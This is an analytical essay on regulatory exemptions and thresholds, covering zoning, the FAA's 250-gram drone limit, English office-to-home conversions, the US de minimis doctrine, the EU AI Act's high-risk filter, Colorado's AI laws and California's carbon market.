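In the United States, local zoning ordinances list the uses that each district allows. They also allow accessory uses, which are subordinate to the main use of a plot and customarily go with it, such as a garage beside a house. These need no separate approval. Most ordinances also allow home occupations, which are businesses that residents run from home. The usual conditions limit the share of floor area, often to a quarter, and the number of outside employees, often to one or none, and rule out noise, smells or traffic beyond what a house would normally produce. A piano teacher who sees one pupil at a time would meet these conditions, but a driving school that parks six cars in the street would not, even if it used only a desk in the hall.

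Some ordinances limit the effect directly. New York City's 1961 zoning resolution set performance standards for factories, with maximum levels of noise, vibration, smoke and odour. A standard like this needs no proxy, so a quiet forge can operate where a noisy bakery can't. But to check the noise limit, an inspector needs a sound meter and has to arrive while the machines are running. The owner also may not know whether the factory complies until after paying for it.

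English law also exempts accessory uses. Planning control does not apply when householders use their house, garden or outbuildings for a purpose "incidental to the enjoyment of the dwellinghouse". The law sets no numerical limit. In *Wallington v Secretary of State for Wales*, reported in 1991, a woman kept 44 dogs at her home as a hobby, and the council ordered her to keep no more than six. The Court of Appeal upheld the order. The judges reasoned that a hobby was not incidental to a home merely because the occupier sincerely enjoyed it. They asked what was reasonable, considering what people normally do in their houses, the location, the size of the house and its land, and the nature and scale of the activity.

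An exemption for all unpaid activities would have covered the 44 pets, even though neighbours would hear the same barking from them as from 44 dogs in a commercial kennel. The court's test depended on scale and setting instead, but owners could not know in advance whether a seventh dog would be too many.

### How the drone limit came to be 250 grams

Officials rarely publish the calculations behind a threshold, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, did so for drones. In October 2015 it announced that hobbyists would have to register their drones. It gave a task force of 25 companies and associations, including Amazon, Walmart, drone makers and pilots' groups, less than 30 days to advise on the details. One question was which drones posed too little risk to need registration.

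Task force members considered speed, altitude, cameras and flight time before choosing weight, which owners could easily understand and apply. The FAA's *Task Force Recommendations Final Report* (2015) bases its calculation on earlier research, assuming that an object that strikes a person's head with 80 joules of kinetic energy has a 30% chance of killing them. A one-kilogram weight dropped from about eight metres has that much energy when it lands.

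The next step was to find the weight of a drone that would hit the ground with 80 joules. A drone that fails in mid-air speeds up until air resistance balances its weight, and from then on it falls at a constant speed *V*:

½ × *ρ* × *S* × *C* × *V*<sup>2</sup> = *m* × *g*

Here *ρ* is the density of air (1.225 kilograms per cubic metre), *S* the area that the drone presents to the air, *C* its drag coefficient, which measures how poorly streamlined it is, *m* its mass and *g* the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 metres per second squared). The task force assumed an area of 0.02 square metres, or 10 by 20 centimetres, and a drag coefficient of 0.3. Kinetic energy *E* is ½ × *m* × *V*<sup>2</sup>, so combining the two equations gives:

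*E* = *m*<sup>2</sup> × *g* / (*ρ* × *S* × *C*)

For 80 joules, *m*<sup>2</sup> is 80 × 1.225 × 0.02 × 0.3 / 9.81, or 0.06, so the mass *m* is 0.245 kilograms. The task force put this at 250 grams, falling at about 25 metres per second. Energy grows with the square of the mass here, so a drone of the same shape that weighs twice as much hits with four times the energy.

The task force then estimated how often a 250-gram drone would kill somebody. It guessed that a drone would fail once in every 100 hours of flight. It assumed a dense city with 10,000 people per square mile, or 0.0039 per square metre, of whom a fifth were outdoors and exposed. The expected number of deaths per flight hour is then:

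0.02 × 0.0039 × 0.2 × 0.3 / 100 = 4.7 × 10<sup>−8</sup>

That is about one death in 21 million hours. The task force compared this with the actual risk in private and other general aviation, which it put at about 5 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, roughly a thousand times higher, and with the acceptable level for commercial air transport, 10<sup>−9</sup>, about 47 times lower. It judged the drone's risk reasonably acceptable and recommended exempting drones weighing up to 250 grams, counting anything they carried, and the FAA adopted that limit.

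The 250-gram cutoff came from the decision to stop at 80 joules, and the comparison with other aircraft mattered much less than it appears to. Weight affects the risk estimate mainly through the 30% chance that a blow kills. If every blow killed, the risk would rise only to 1.6 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, still some 300 times lower than in general aviation. A much heavier drone would therefore have passed the same test, and some members asked why drones should ever have to be safer than private planes.

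Members also disagreed about the number. Some thought it was so low that toy owners would have to register and would lose respect for the scheme, while others wanted no exemption at all. Pilots' groups objected that the calculation left out collisions with aircraft, for which nobody had data, even though these are the accidents most likely to kill many people at once. All members agreed that the number was only for registration and that the FAA should not base operating restrictions on it unless safety required it.

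Stockwell and Schulman (2016) gave the fullest criticism in *Defining a Lowest-Risk UAS Category*. They worked for DJI, a drone maker with a seat on the task force and an interest in a higher limit, but their correction to the drag coefficient is convincing. They replace 0.3, which suits a sports car, with 1, which they consider more realistic for a drone with four arms and propellers. With that value, the formula gives about 25 joules for a 250-gram drone and reaches 80 joules at about 450 grams. A somewhat larger frame raises the limit to 550 grams.

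They also traced the 30% figure to its origin. The task force took it from a 2012 report by MITRE, an American research organisation, which had copied a graph from a British defence paper on debris from explosions. That paper drew on two American military documents, which relied on a 1968 computer model of casualties in a nuclear war. The model's creators had data only on objects lighter than 10 grams, which they extrapolated to 50 kilograms. Because they assumed the war had destroyed the hospitals, they counted one superficial wound in ten as fatal.

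To show how far off the curve was, Stockwell and Schulman compared it with police beanbag rounds and similar projectiles, which carry about 160 to 250 joules. The curve predicts that 80% to 95% of hits would kill, but American records of 782 injuries include only 8 deaths, or 1%. From this evidence, and the assumption that only a third of a drone's energy passes into the person it hits, they argued for a limit of about 2 kilograms. This part of the case is weaker, because the task force's 30% was for a blow to the head, while police officers usually aim such rounds at the body, and the one-third figure came from preliminary research. Their evidence supports a limit of perhaps 500 grams better than one of 2 kilograms.

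The most useful thing they did was to put plausible extremes into the task force's own formula:

| Factor | Experienced pilot, empty park | Task force | Novice, busy beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per flight hour | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| People per square metre | 0.000001 | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| Area of impact, square metres | 0.1 | 0.02 | 10 |
| Share of people exposed | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Chance that a blow kills | 0.01 | 0.3 | 1 |
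| Deaths per flight hour | 10<sup>−13</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>−8</sup> | 10<sup>−2</sup> |

The results differ by a factor of a hundred billion, and the chance that a blow kills accounts for only a factor of a hundred. Where and how well people fly matters far more than the drone's weight. But buyers can read the weight on the box, while nobody knows at the time of sale whether the drone will be flown over a beach.

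### Drone weight limits in 2026

The 250-gram threshold soon had uses beyond registration. Since 2021 the FAA's commercial rules have let pilots fly drones of up to 250 grams over other people without the safety tests that heavier models need, provided that no exposed rotor could cut skin. The task force had warned against this kind of operating rule. American hobbyists still have to register only drones above 250 grams, while anyone who flies for work has to register every drone.

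The European Union requires operators to register if a drone weighs 250 grams or more, or could transfer more than 80 joules to a person. They must also register a lighter drone if it has a camera or another sensor that can capture personal data, unless it is legally a toy. Since 1 January 2026, Britain has required anyone who flies a drone of 100 grams or more outdoors to pass an online theory test. The limit used to be 250 grams, and by then many manufacturers were building camera drones that weighed 249. The owner must also register if a drone of 100 grams or more has a camera. The camera conditions address privacy, a harm that does not depend on a drone's weight.

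### Offices into flats

In May 2013 the government used permitted development for a much larger change than a house extension, letting developers turn offices into homes without applying for planning permission. They needed only "prior approval", in which the council checks a short list of matters set by central government, such as traffic, contamination and flooding. Councils can't add to the list. The aim was to get more homes built. The prior impact assessment predicted little uptake and few homes in unsuitable places, according to Housing Today's *Commercial-to-residential PDR has failed*.

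Both predictions were wrong. One conversion in Hounslow, in west London, put 297 flats in a former television headquarters on a business park, beside a major road and near factories and a waste transfer station. Slade and colleagues report that the council refused approval because of the extra traffic, and that the developer won on appeal. Elsewhere in the borough, a developer added more than 400 flats to one site through a series of separate notifications, without anyone having to count the flats together or consult the neighbours.

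The government commissioned University College London (UCL) to study the results. The researchers looked at homes created between 2015 and 2018 in 11 areas of England. They visited 639 buildings and analysed 240 schemes in detail, which had produced 3,156 homes. The law firm Freeths' *Government study concludes that permitted development residential schemes create "worse quality" homes* (2020) gives the comparison: 138 of the schemes had used prior approval and 102 had gone through full planning permission. The main differences appear in UCL's own summary, which the Institute of Historic Building Conservation reprinted in *Government publishes UCL-led research on permitted development housing quality*, and in Local Government Lawyer's *Independent report finds homes created under PDR offer worse residential environments*:

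| Measure | Prior approval | Planning permission |
|---|---|---|
| Homes that met the national space standard | 22.1% | 73.4% |
| Homes with windows on one side only | 72% | 29.5% |
| Studios and one-bedroom homes | 68.9% | 44.1% |
| Homes with a balcony, garden or other private outdoor space | 3.5% | 23.1% |
| Schemes in mainly commercial areas, such as industrial estates | 7.9% | 1.0% |

Some flats were as small as 16 square metres, against a standard of 37 for a one-person studio, and ten homes appeared to have no windows. The University of Sheffield's *Low quality housing being built under permitted development rights, research finds* describes an earlier study of 568 buildings, which found that only 30% of the homes met the space standard. The UCL team found no real difference in energy ratings, changes to the outside of buildings or access to local services.

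Developers chose their own route, and those who wanted to build tiny flats had every reason to choose prior approval. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the kind of project each route attracted. This does little to defend the exemption, because attracting such projects is one of its effects. But more than a quarter of the homes that went through planning permission also fell short on space.

Ministers defended the policy. A spokesperson correctly told Inside Housing, in *Permitted development creates worse quality homes says government commissioned report*, that the research had found little difference on average in appearance, energy performance or access to services. Lord Greenhalgh, a minister, argued in Parallel Parliament's *Business Premises* (2020) that the homes were largely a windfall that the planning system might not otherwise have delivered, and that they spared greenfield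 land. Ben Clifford, who led the UCL study, disagreed, saying in Housing Today's *UCL academic says PD homes come at the cost of really poor quality housing*, "In most cases, I do not think the price is worth it."

Greenhalgh's argument is the better defence, and the study could not settle it because it compared only homes that exist. For some tenants, the alternative to a cramped flat may have been no flat. Councils also place homeless families in these buildings, and those families have little choice, which weakens the argument that the harm isn't an externality because tenants agreed to live there. Other costs clearly fall on outsiders, since many developers who used prior approval paid nothing towards the schools, roads and surgeries that the new residents would need. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, estimated that the exemption had led to the loss of more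 than 13,500 affordable homes in four years, though that assumes developers would have gone ahead under the usual terms.

The government later added limits that matched the harms in the study. From August 2020, councils could refuse a conversion whose rooms lacked adequate natural light. In September the housing secretary, Robert Jenrick, announced that all new homes under these rights would have to meet the space standard. *Space standards to apply to new homes delivered through Permitted Development Rights*, from the national standards body BSI, attributes the small homes to "a minority of developers". Nearly four in five homes in the UCL sample were too small, so this can be right only if that minority built most of the homes in the sample.

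Ministers widened the exemption again in 2024 by removing a limit on floor space, so a commercial building of any size now qualifies. Loc (2026) reported in *Hammersmith office building approved for 139-home conversion* that a four-storey office building in Hammersmith received prior approval in November 2026 for 139 rental homes, all but eight of them each for one person.

UCL published the *Final Research Report* of a later, larger project on 28 October 2026. The TCPA, a partner in the project, gives the main findings in *Why deregulated office to housing conversions must end*. The researchers identified more than 77,000 converted homes, 85% of them in former offices, and estimated that 289,000 people live in them. That is about 3.75 people per home, compared with about 2.4 in the average household in England, so either the crowding is severe or the estimate is too high. Three in four residents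 who answered a survey reported at least one problem with the quality of their home, but without a matching figure for other flats, it is hard to say how much of this is due to the exemption.

The findings on location are harder to dismiss. Nearly half of the converted homes in London are within 50 metres of a major road, and about two in five across England have a waste facility, vehicle repair shop or similar site nearby. A space standard does not address either problem, and air pollution from traffic is not among the matters a council may consider before giving prior approval.

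## The case for judging each use: legal doctrines on trifles

A fixed limit goes wrong when the harm depends on something the limit leaves out, as with the converted offices next to waste sites. The alternative is to judge whether each use is trivial, as the Court of Appeal did with the 44 dogs. Since 1979, American courts have been working out when a government agency may exempt trifles on its own initiative. More recently, lawmakers in the European Union and Colorado have written tests of triviality into their AI laws and left companies to apply them to their own products.

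### What an American agency may overlook

The leading American case is about pollution from factories. In 1977 Congress required a permit for large new sources of air pollution in areas where the air was still clean, and for changes to existing plants that increased their emissions. Read literally, this covered a change that added one kilogram of soot a year. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) added some exemptions, and both industry and environmental groups sued.

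In *Alabama Power v. Costle* (1979), the federal appeals court in Washington held that most statutes let an agency overlook trifles even if they don't mention an exemption, since Congress would rarely want people to do pointless work. But the agency must show that regulating the activity would bring a "gain of trivial or no value". If regulation would do some good but cost more than the good is worth, the agency can grant an exemption only if the particular statute lets it weigh costs against benefits.

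*Alabama Power* allows much narrower exemptions than the fixed-cost argument for exempting small firms. Bradford would exempt a firm if a rule cost it £2,000 and avoided £1,200 of harm. An agency relying on *Alabama Power* could not exempt that firm, because £1,200 of harm is not trivial, but it could if the rule avoided only £3 of harm.

The EPA revised its rules in 1980 and set a separate level for each pollutant. A plant could add less than 40 tons of sulphur dioxide a year without triggering the permit rules, but for lead the limit was 0.6 tons.

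The doctrine does not apply where Congress has allowed no exceptions. A 1960 law forbids the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve any colouring for food, medicines or cosmetics if it finds that the colouring causes cancer in people or animals. The FDA nevertheless approved two such dyes for cosmetics worn on the skin, because it considered the danger negligible. Its worst-case estimates of the lifetime risk of cancer were one in 9 million for Red No. 19 and one in 19 billion for Orange No. 17. If all 242 million Americans of the time had faced the worst-case risk, Red No. 19 would have caused about 27 cancers over their lifetimes, and Orange No. 17 almost certainly none.

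In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the same court accepted that these risks were tiny, comparing them with the lifetime risk of about one in a million from eating one peanut every 250 days that contains the permitted amount of a natural mould toxin. It still ruled the approvals unlawful, because the wording of the ban was absolute and the debates in Congress suggested that members had intended it to be. Congress relaxed the equivalent rule for pesticide residues in 1996, but the ban on colourings remains. In January 2025 the FDA revoked its approval of Red No. 3 in food because the dye causes cancer in male rats, although the agency said the mechanism does not occur in humans.

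Agencies are most tempted to stretch the doctrine when a rule would bring more work than they can handle. In 2010 the EPA was about to apply the 1977 permit rules to greenhouse gases, which even ordinary buildings emit in large amounts. It expected applications for construction permits to rise from about 800 a year to nearly 82,000 under the statutory limits of 100 or 250 tons a year, so it raised the limits for these gases to at least 75,000 tons. In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the agency could not change limits that Congress had set in the statute. The Court accepted that the EPA could ignore trivial amounts of greenhouse gas from plants that needed a permit anyway, but the agency had chosen 75,000 tons to keep the work manageable, without considering what amount was trivial.

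In *Waterkeeper Alliance v. EPA* (2017), the court struck down an exemption because the reports it excused had some use. Two federal laws require reports from anyone who releases more than a set amount of a hazardous substance. The amount is 100 pounds a day for ammonia and for hydrogen sulphide, both of which rise from manure. In 2008 the EPA excused farms from most reports about fumes from animal waste, arguing that it was unlikely ever to send an emergency team in response. Comments sent to the EPA showed that when farmers stir a manure pit, hydrogen sulphide can quickly reach levels that have killed people. They also showed that some local officials wanted the reports to help them trace a smell or prepare for an emergency. The court concluded that the EPA could not dismiss the reports as trivial. Congress restored much of the exemption by statute in March 2018.

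In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (June 2024), the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, under which judges accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute merely because it was reasonable. The doctrine on trifles probably survives that decision, because it rests on a presumption about what legislators mean. In a 1992 tax case involving Wrigley, the Supreme Court called the maxim part of the background against which legislatures pass all their laws. The doctrine is also older than *Chevron*, since *Alabama Power* was decided five years earlier.

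Agencies can no longer expect courts to defer to them on whether a statute leaves room for exemptions, but the dye case suggests that courts never deferred much on this question. The de minimis doctrine may matter more now. In *Waterkeeper* the EPA argued both that the statute was ambiguous and that the reports were trivial. The ambiguity argument is now weaker, so an agency in the same position would need better evidence of triviality.

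### The filter in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act lets the company that makes a system judge first whether it is high-risk. Annex III lists uses in eight areas, including employment, education, credit and policing. A system intended for one of these uses is normally high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. The Act lightens some of these duties for smaller firms, but this relief does not affect whether a system is high-risk. Under Article 6(3), known as the filter, a provider can treat a listed system as not high-risk if the system meets any one of four conditions.

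The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples for each:

| Condition | Would qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" for the official who decides |
| It improves the result of work that a person has finished | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
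| It detects departures from past decisions, and a person properly reviews what it finds | Comparing completed benefit checks with earlier ones | Working out criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| It prepares for an assessment | Finding the law and guidance relevant to a benefit claim | Recommending an outcome for the claim |

A system that meets a condition is exempt without anyone having to estimate the harm, even if some risk remains, because the conditions are meant to pick out systems that do not materially influence a decision. The conditions are therefore also a proxy for harm, though a closer one than staff numbers. The European Commission reads them narrowly. A provider can't qualify simply by requiring a person to sign off on each result, and modules that together influence a decision count as one system, even if each would be exempt alone.

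None of the conditions exempts a system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things like their performance at work, health, reliability or behaviour. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, but using those facts to predict their behaviour is. In one of the Commission's examples, an employer uses a system to check whether its recruiters are departing from past hiring practice. The third condition could cover this, but if the system also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, it is profiling them and stays high-risk. The exclusion covers many of the uses that worry people most, because scoring job applicants or borrowers involves evaluating them.

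The provider decides alone whether its system qualifies. Before release, it has to write down what the system is for, why it would otherwise be high-risk, which condition it meets and why, and why it does not profile anyone. The provider must also register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask for the document, reclassify the system, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to escape the rules.

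### The dispute over registration

EU lawmakers have argued about self-assessment since before the Act passed. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted providers to notify a national authority, which would have had three months to object. The final text dropped this check but kept registration, so outsiders learn that a company has exempted itself mainly from the database.

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed ending registration for these systems. Niestadt (2026) explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, that the proposal was part of a package meant to fix problems with the Act and reduce its burden. The Commission thought it was disproportionate to make companies register systems that by definition posed no significant risk. Companies would still have had to write the assessment and show it to any authority that asked.

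The EU's data protection authorities opposed the change in a joint opinion in January 2026, arguing that it would make providers less accountable and encourage them to claim the exemption without good reason. Their argument is stronger, because an authority is unlikely to ask for a provider's assessment of a system it has never heard of. Registration also takes little work, since the provider has already done the analysis and only needs to fill in a short form.

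Negotiators for Parliament and the national governments sided with the critics in May 2026. Digital Watch's *EU reaches provisional deal on targeted AI Act changes* lists registration among the duties they reinstated. Parliament approved the deal by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The adopted law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

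The Commission did get a shorter form. The older text, in Statewatch's *Annex II*, required providers to give a short summary of the grounds for the exemption and list the member states where the system was available. The current version, the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, omits both. Providers still register their name, the system's name and purpose, and the condition they rely on. A journalist could therefore spot a system for ranking job applicants that claims to perform a narrow procedural task, but would have to guess the provider's reasoning in a less obvious case.

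The draft guidelines came out on 19 May 2026, and the Commission took comments until 23 July. In January, *AI developers set to see how to escape AI Act's tighter regime* (Bertuzzi, 2026) had reported that the guidelines would spell out what a provider must document, and the draft does so. The filter applies only from 2 December 2027, so nobody yet knows how many providers will use it or how often they will be wrong.

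### Colorado's two laws

Colorado has moved in two years from an exemption based on staff numbers to a test of a system's influence on decisions. Its Senate Bill 24-205, passed in 2024, was the first comprehensive AI law in an American state. Businesses that used high-risk systems to help decide on jobs, loans or housing had to run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact and publish a statement about the systems they used. The law excused businesses with fewer than 50 full-time employees from these duties if they did not train the system on their own data and used it as its developer intended. These businesses still had to tell people when a system was helping to make a decision about them.

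Staff numbers were a poor guide to harm here too. A letting agency with eight staff could skip the impact assessment while using software to screen applicants for 2,000 flats, but a bakery with 60 staff had to complete one to use AI to sort a few job applications.

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act but complained of its "complex compliance regime", and later formed a working group to revise it. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in federal court, and the state's attorney general agreed not to enforce it for the time being. Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that the lawsuit could delay it.

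The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* drops the 2024 law's small-business exemption, as the law firm blog Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor notes. The bill covers an automated tool only if it materially influences a decision about a person's education, job, home, finances, insurance, health care or essential public services. The tool's output must be a "non-de minimis factor" in the decision, and it must affect the outcome, for example by ranking people, scoring them or narrowing the options. "Incidental, trivial, or clerical" uses don't count. The 2024 law had a lower bar, requiring only that the output could alter the outcome.

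The bill also excludes calculators, spell-checkers and spam filters, along with tools used solely to summarise, organise or translate information for human review. It excludes a chatbot that answers questions if nobody markets it or sets it up for these decisions and its terms of use forbid them.

The duties are lighter than before, which probably made it easier to drop the size exemption. Risk programmes and impact assessments are no longer compulsory. A deployer must post a notice that it uses such a tool. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's part in it. The person can then have wrong data corrected and ask for a human to reconsider, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

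### One hiring tool under both tests

Suppose a dental practice in Denver with 12 staff advertises for a receptionist and receives 80 applications. It pays for a tool that reads each CV and scores the applicant from 0 to 100. The practice manager reads the 15 highest-scoring CVs and hires one of those applicants.

The tool processes personal data to produce a score that guides a decision, so it is the kind of technology the Colorado law covers. Because it produces a score, it does not qualify for the exclusion for tools that only organise information. The decision is about a job, which is on the list. The score is plainly more than a trivial factor, because it determined which CVs the manager read. It also affected the outcome, because 65 people had no chance after the ranking. The practice must therefore post a notice before using the tool and give at least those 65 people an explanation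 within 30 days. Under the 2024 law, it could have skipped the impact assessment because it had only 12 staff.

The answer can change if the manager works differently:

| Use of the tool | Colorado's 2026 law | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| The manager reads only the 15 CVs with the highest scores | Covered | High-risk |
| She reads all 80 CVs and uses the scores to choose between two finalists | Probably covered | High-risk |
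| She reads all 80 CVs, chooses, then looks at the scores and changes nothing | Probably not covered | High-risk |
| The tool copies the CVs into one format and gives no scores | Not covered | Exempt, if the provider documents and registers it |

The EU column hardly changes because classification depends on what the provider intends the system for, not on how one manager uses it. Recruitment is a listed use, and scoring applicants is profiling, so the filter can't apply to any version that scores them. Only the last version qualifies for the filter, as a narrow procedural task.

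Colorado's test fits the manager's actual conduct better, but she may not know in time whether it covers her tool, because the notice is due before the tool influences a decision. Suppose she plans to look at the scores only after choosing, then notices that someone she rejected scored 97 and changes her mind. The tool is now covered, and the notice is late. A careful employer would therefore post the notice even if the manager didn't expect the scores to affect her choice.

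Colorado's exclusion for summaries is a weak point, because it covers any tool used solely to summarise information for human review, however much the summary sways the reader. Suppose a hiring tool gives no score but writes three lines about each applicant, and leaves out that one of them ran a hotel reception for six years. That omission could lose her the job just as a low score could. The EU draft is stricter, because a preparatory function loses its exemption if its output materially influences how someone examines an individual case.

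### Accuracy, proof and who decides

Judging each use may be the most accurate of the approaches discussed so far. It would cover the eight-person letting agency, and would leave out the bakery if its software only put applications into folders. But neither the EU nor the Colorado test counts how many people a tool affects, so both can cover a tool that an employer uses for a single vacancy.

Judging each use accurately takes work. In the Commission's draft, the part on listed uses alone runs to nearly 150 pages, and a small company may need a lawyer to apply it. Bradford counted this kind of cost against exemptions. The EU spreads the cost better, since a provider with 5,000 customers writes one assessment. In Colorado, developers have to document their tools, but each deployer still has to judge its own use, though the lighter duties there make this less serious. If an employer only has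 to add a notice to a web page in advance, posting it costs less than an hour of legal advice on whether it was necessary.

The incentive to judge oneself exempt is a bigger problem, and the New York City hiring law, which Bommasani and colleagues criticised on this point, gives some evidence of it. The law requires a yearly bias audit of software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. Outsiders can't tell whether the other employers used no such software, decided that theirs fell outside the law, or ignored it.

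Colorado's law has the same weakness. Only deployers of covered tools have to keep records, so a practice that decides its tool is not covered doesn't have to record why. Until 2030, the attorney general generally has to give an offender 60 days to fix a violation before going to court, if it can be fixed and was neither knowing nor repeated, so a first mistake has few consequences. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the law would need 0.4 of an extra full-time employee. One part-time official can't examine how thousands of employers use their software, and private individuals can't sue under the law.

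American administrative law handles this incentive better, because the agency must justify an exemption in public, with evidence that opponents can challenge in court. Opponents overturned the farm exemption this way. But this process would be far too slow for individual AI tools and works best for whole classes of activity. The EU's filter is a compromise in which the company decides but leaves a written record and a public entry.

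Colorado could narrow the gap without a new statute. The attorney general has the power to write rules on what counts as material influence, including presumptions, examples and objective indicators. A rule could presume that any score or ranking of applicants materially influences a hiring decision unless the employer proves otherwise. That would settle most cases easily and give employers a reason to keep records. It would also bring back some of the crudeness of a fixed limit, since the manager who read all 80 CVs before looking at the scores would have to prove that she did.

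## The case for lighter duties instead of exemptions

When Colorado stopped exempting small employers, it also cut what its law required of everyone. Some critics of exemptions would take this approach generally, covering every party, however small, and letting the duties grow with scale or risk. Their main complaint is that an exemption lets a firm avoid the whole cost of a rule by staying small, even if it does nothing to make its product safer. The regulator may also never hear of the firm.

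### Pierce's argument

In his 1998 article *Small Is Not Beautiful*, Richard Pierce argued that small firms cause more than their share of harm. According to Bradford, Pierce accepted that exemptions explain part of the excess, since exempt firms may lawfully do things that larger firms may not, but he thought some excess would remain without them. He also complained that agencies spend a disproportionate share of their enforcement effort on large firms. In his view, a rule is good if its benefits exceed its costs and should not exist otherwise, so small firms need no special treatment.

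Evidence from workplace safety gives him some support. *Environmental Law's Antitrust Paradox*, a 2021 post on the law blog Legal Planet, quotes the research institute RAND as saying that smaller American workplaces have higher injury and death rates, but that inspecting thousands of them costs so much that agencies concentrate on larger ones. RAND also suggests that the worst problems may be at medium-sized firms, because the owner of a very small firm is usually on site.

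Bradford answers that there is still a break-even size even if Pierce is right. If a rule costs each firm £2,000 and prevents £1,000 of harm at a firm that makes 100 units, exempting that firm still saves money.

This answers Pierce only if the rule must apply in full or not at all. Suppose a cheaper version of the rule costs the 100-unit firm £200 and prevents half the harm, a benefit of £500. Applying the full rule to that firm produces a net loss of £1,000, exempting it produces no gain or loss, and applying the cheaper version produces a net gain of £300. The case for lighter duties is strongest where a small part of the work the rule requires prevents much of the harm.

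### What happens at the line

Suppose a law on public chatbots sets a threshold of 1,000 users, and its full duties cost £2,000 a year. Lawmakers could replace a complete exemption with duties in tiers, with a charge only on the excess above the threshold, or with a short notice that every exempt operator has to file. With invented amounts, an operator's yearly costs would be:

| Design | 1,000 users | 1,001 users | 5,000 users |
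|---|---|---|---|
| Complete exemption up to 1,000 users | £0 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Tiers, with £500 of duties added above each of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 users | £0 | £500 | £2,000 |
| Charge of 50p for each user above 1,000 | £0 | £0.50 | £2,000 |
| £20 notice up to 1,000 users, full duties above | £20 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

Bradford illustrates tiers with a rule on disabled access to new buildings. A very small building would need only Braille signs, the cheapest requirement. A medium-sized one would also need flashing lights on its alarms, and a large one would need lifts as well, which are the most expensive requirement but would be used by many people.

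Tiers replace one large jump in obligations with several smaller ones. In *Regulation and small business*, an article for the Australian Treasury, Douglas and Land Pejoska found that tiers can increase a rule's net benefit but can also discourage small firms from growing past each threshold.

The size of this effect depends on the size of the steps. Suppose each chatbot user brings in £2 of profit a year. Under the complete exemption, an operator who would otherwise have 1,900 users does better to stop at 1,000, giving up £1,800 to save £2,000. The same is true of any operator who would otherwise have between 1,001 and 2,000 users, and if operators are spread evenly across that range, they give up about 500 users each on average. A step that adds £500 in costs holds back only operators who would otherwise be within 250 users above it. Four such steps hold back as many operators in total as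 the complete exemption, but each operator gives up only about 125 users on average, so the lost activity falls by three-quarters.

Firms face many rules at once, and the cost increases at their thresholds add up. Kaplow quotes a study of Portuguese labour law by Serguey Braguinsky and colleagues, who found that costs build up gradually with firm size, rather than jumping at a single size, and that this discourages growth. American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, calls special treatment for small firms "just a tax on the growth of successful firms". *To Do* (2018), from the Washington think tank ITIF, suggests favouring new firms instead, possibly by exempting those less than two years old from most regulations. A firm couldn't keep that exemption by turning customers away, though its owners could close it and start another.

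A charge on the excess removes the notch altogether. In the chatbot example, each user above 1,000 still brings in £1.50 after the charge, so the operator has no reason to stop at the line. An operator who earns less than 50p per user would still stop there, but only because each extra user would bring in less than the charge. The design suits taxes and permits better than most AI duties, because an operator can't write a risk assessment for the 1,001st user alone.

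A notice barely changes the incentive to stay small, since crossing the threshold still costs £1,980. But it gives the regulator a list of the parties below the threshold, including any clustered just under it.

### California's carbon market

California requires plants to hold a permit for each tonne of greenhouse gas they emit, but exempts those that emit less than 25,000 tonnes a year. Thresholds in similar schemes range from 2,500 tonnes in the United Kingdom to 100,000 in Alberta. A plant that reaches California's threshold needs permits for all its emissions, not just the excess. At $22 a tonne, a price that permits have reached, a plant just at the threshold would pay about $550,000 if it bought all its permits.

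*Size-Dependent Exemptions in Cap-and-Trade and Aggregate Productivity* (Oumarou, 2024) studies the effects of this exemption using plants' reported emissions from 2008 to 2021. Researchers can study the plants below the exemption threshold because those plants have to report too. On average, 40% of plants were below the threshold, and they produced 1.12% of emissions. Their share of plants rose by more than ten percentage points in 2012, as the scheme began, and reached 50% in 2020.

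Oumarou also compared the spread of plants' emissions before and after the scheme began, and found more plants just under 25,000 tonnes in 2013 than in 2011. The evidence of bunching is weaker than the paper suggests. A statistical test for a sudden drop in the number of plants at the 25,000-tonne line detects a drop in only four of the nine years from 2013 to 2021, and 2013 is not one of them. Among plants that already existed in 2011, it detects a drop in only two years. New plants probably account for most of the bunching, since designing a new plant with lower emissions costs less than rebuilding an existing one.

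To estimate the exemption's cost to the economy, Oumarou built a model of firms that differ in productivity and in how much they pollute, and fitted it to data on California's firms. The model compares the present rules with a scheme that has no exemption, adjusting the carbon price to keep total emissions the same. Without the exemption, output would be 0.05% higher and productivity 0.02% higher. (The abstract gives a productivity gain of 0.2%, ten times the figure in the results.) The gain comes mainly from firms that stay at the threshold to remain exempt. They produce about a third more value from the same labour and capital than firms above the threshold, so the economy would benefit if they grew.

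These figures are rough because the model fits California poorly in places. It puts 3.7% of firms below the threshold, but the real figure is about 40%. It also attributes 44% of emissions to the top fifth of emitters, which actually produce 92%.

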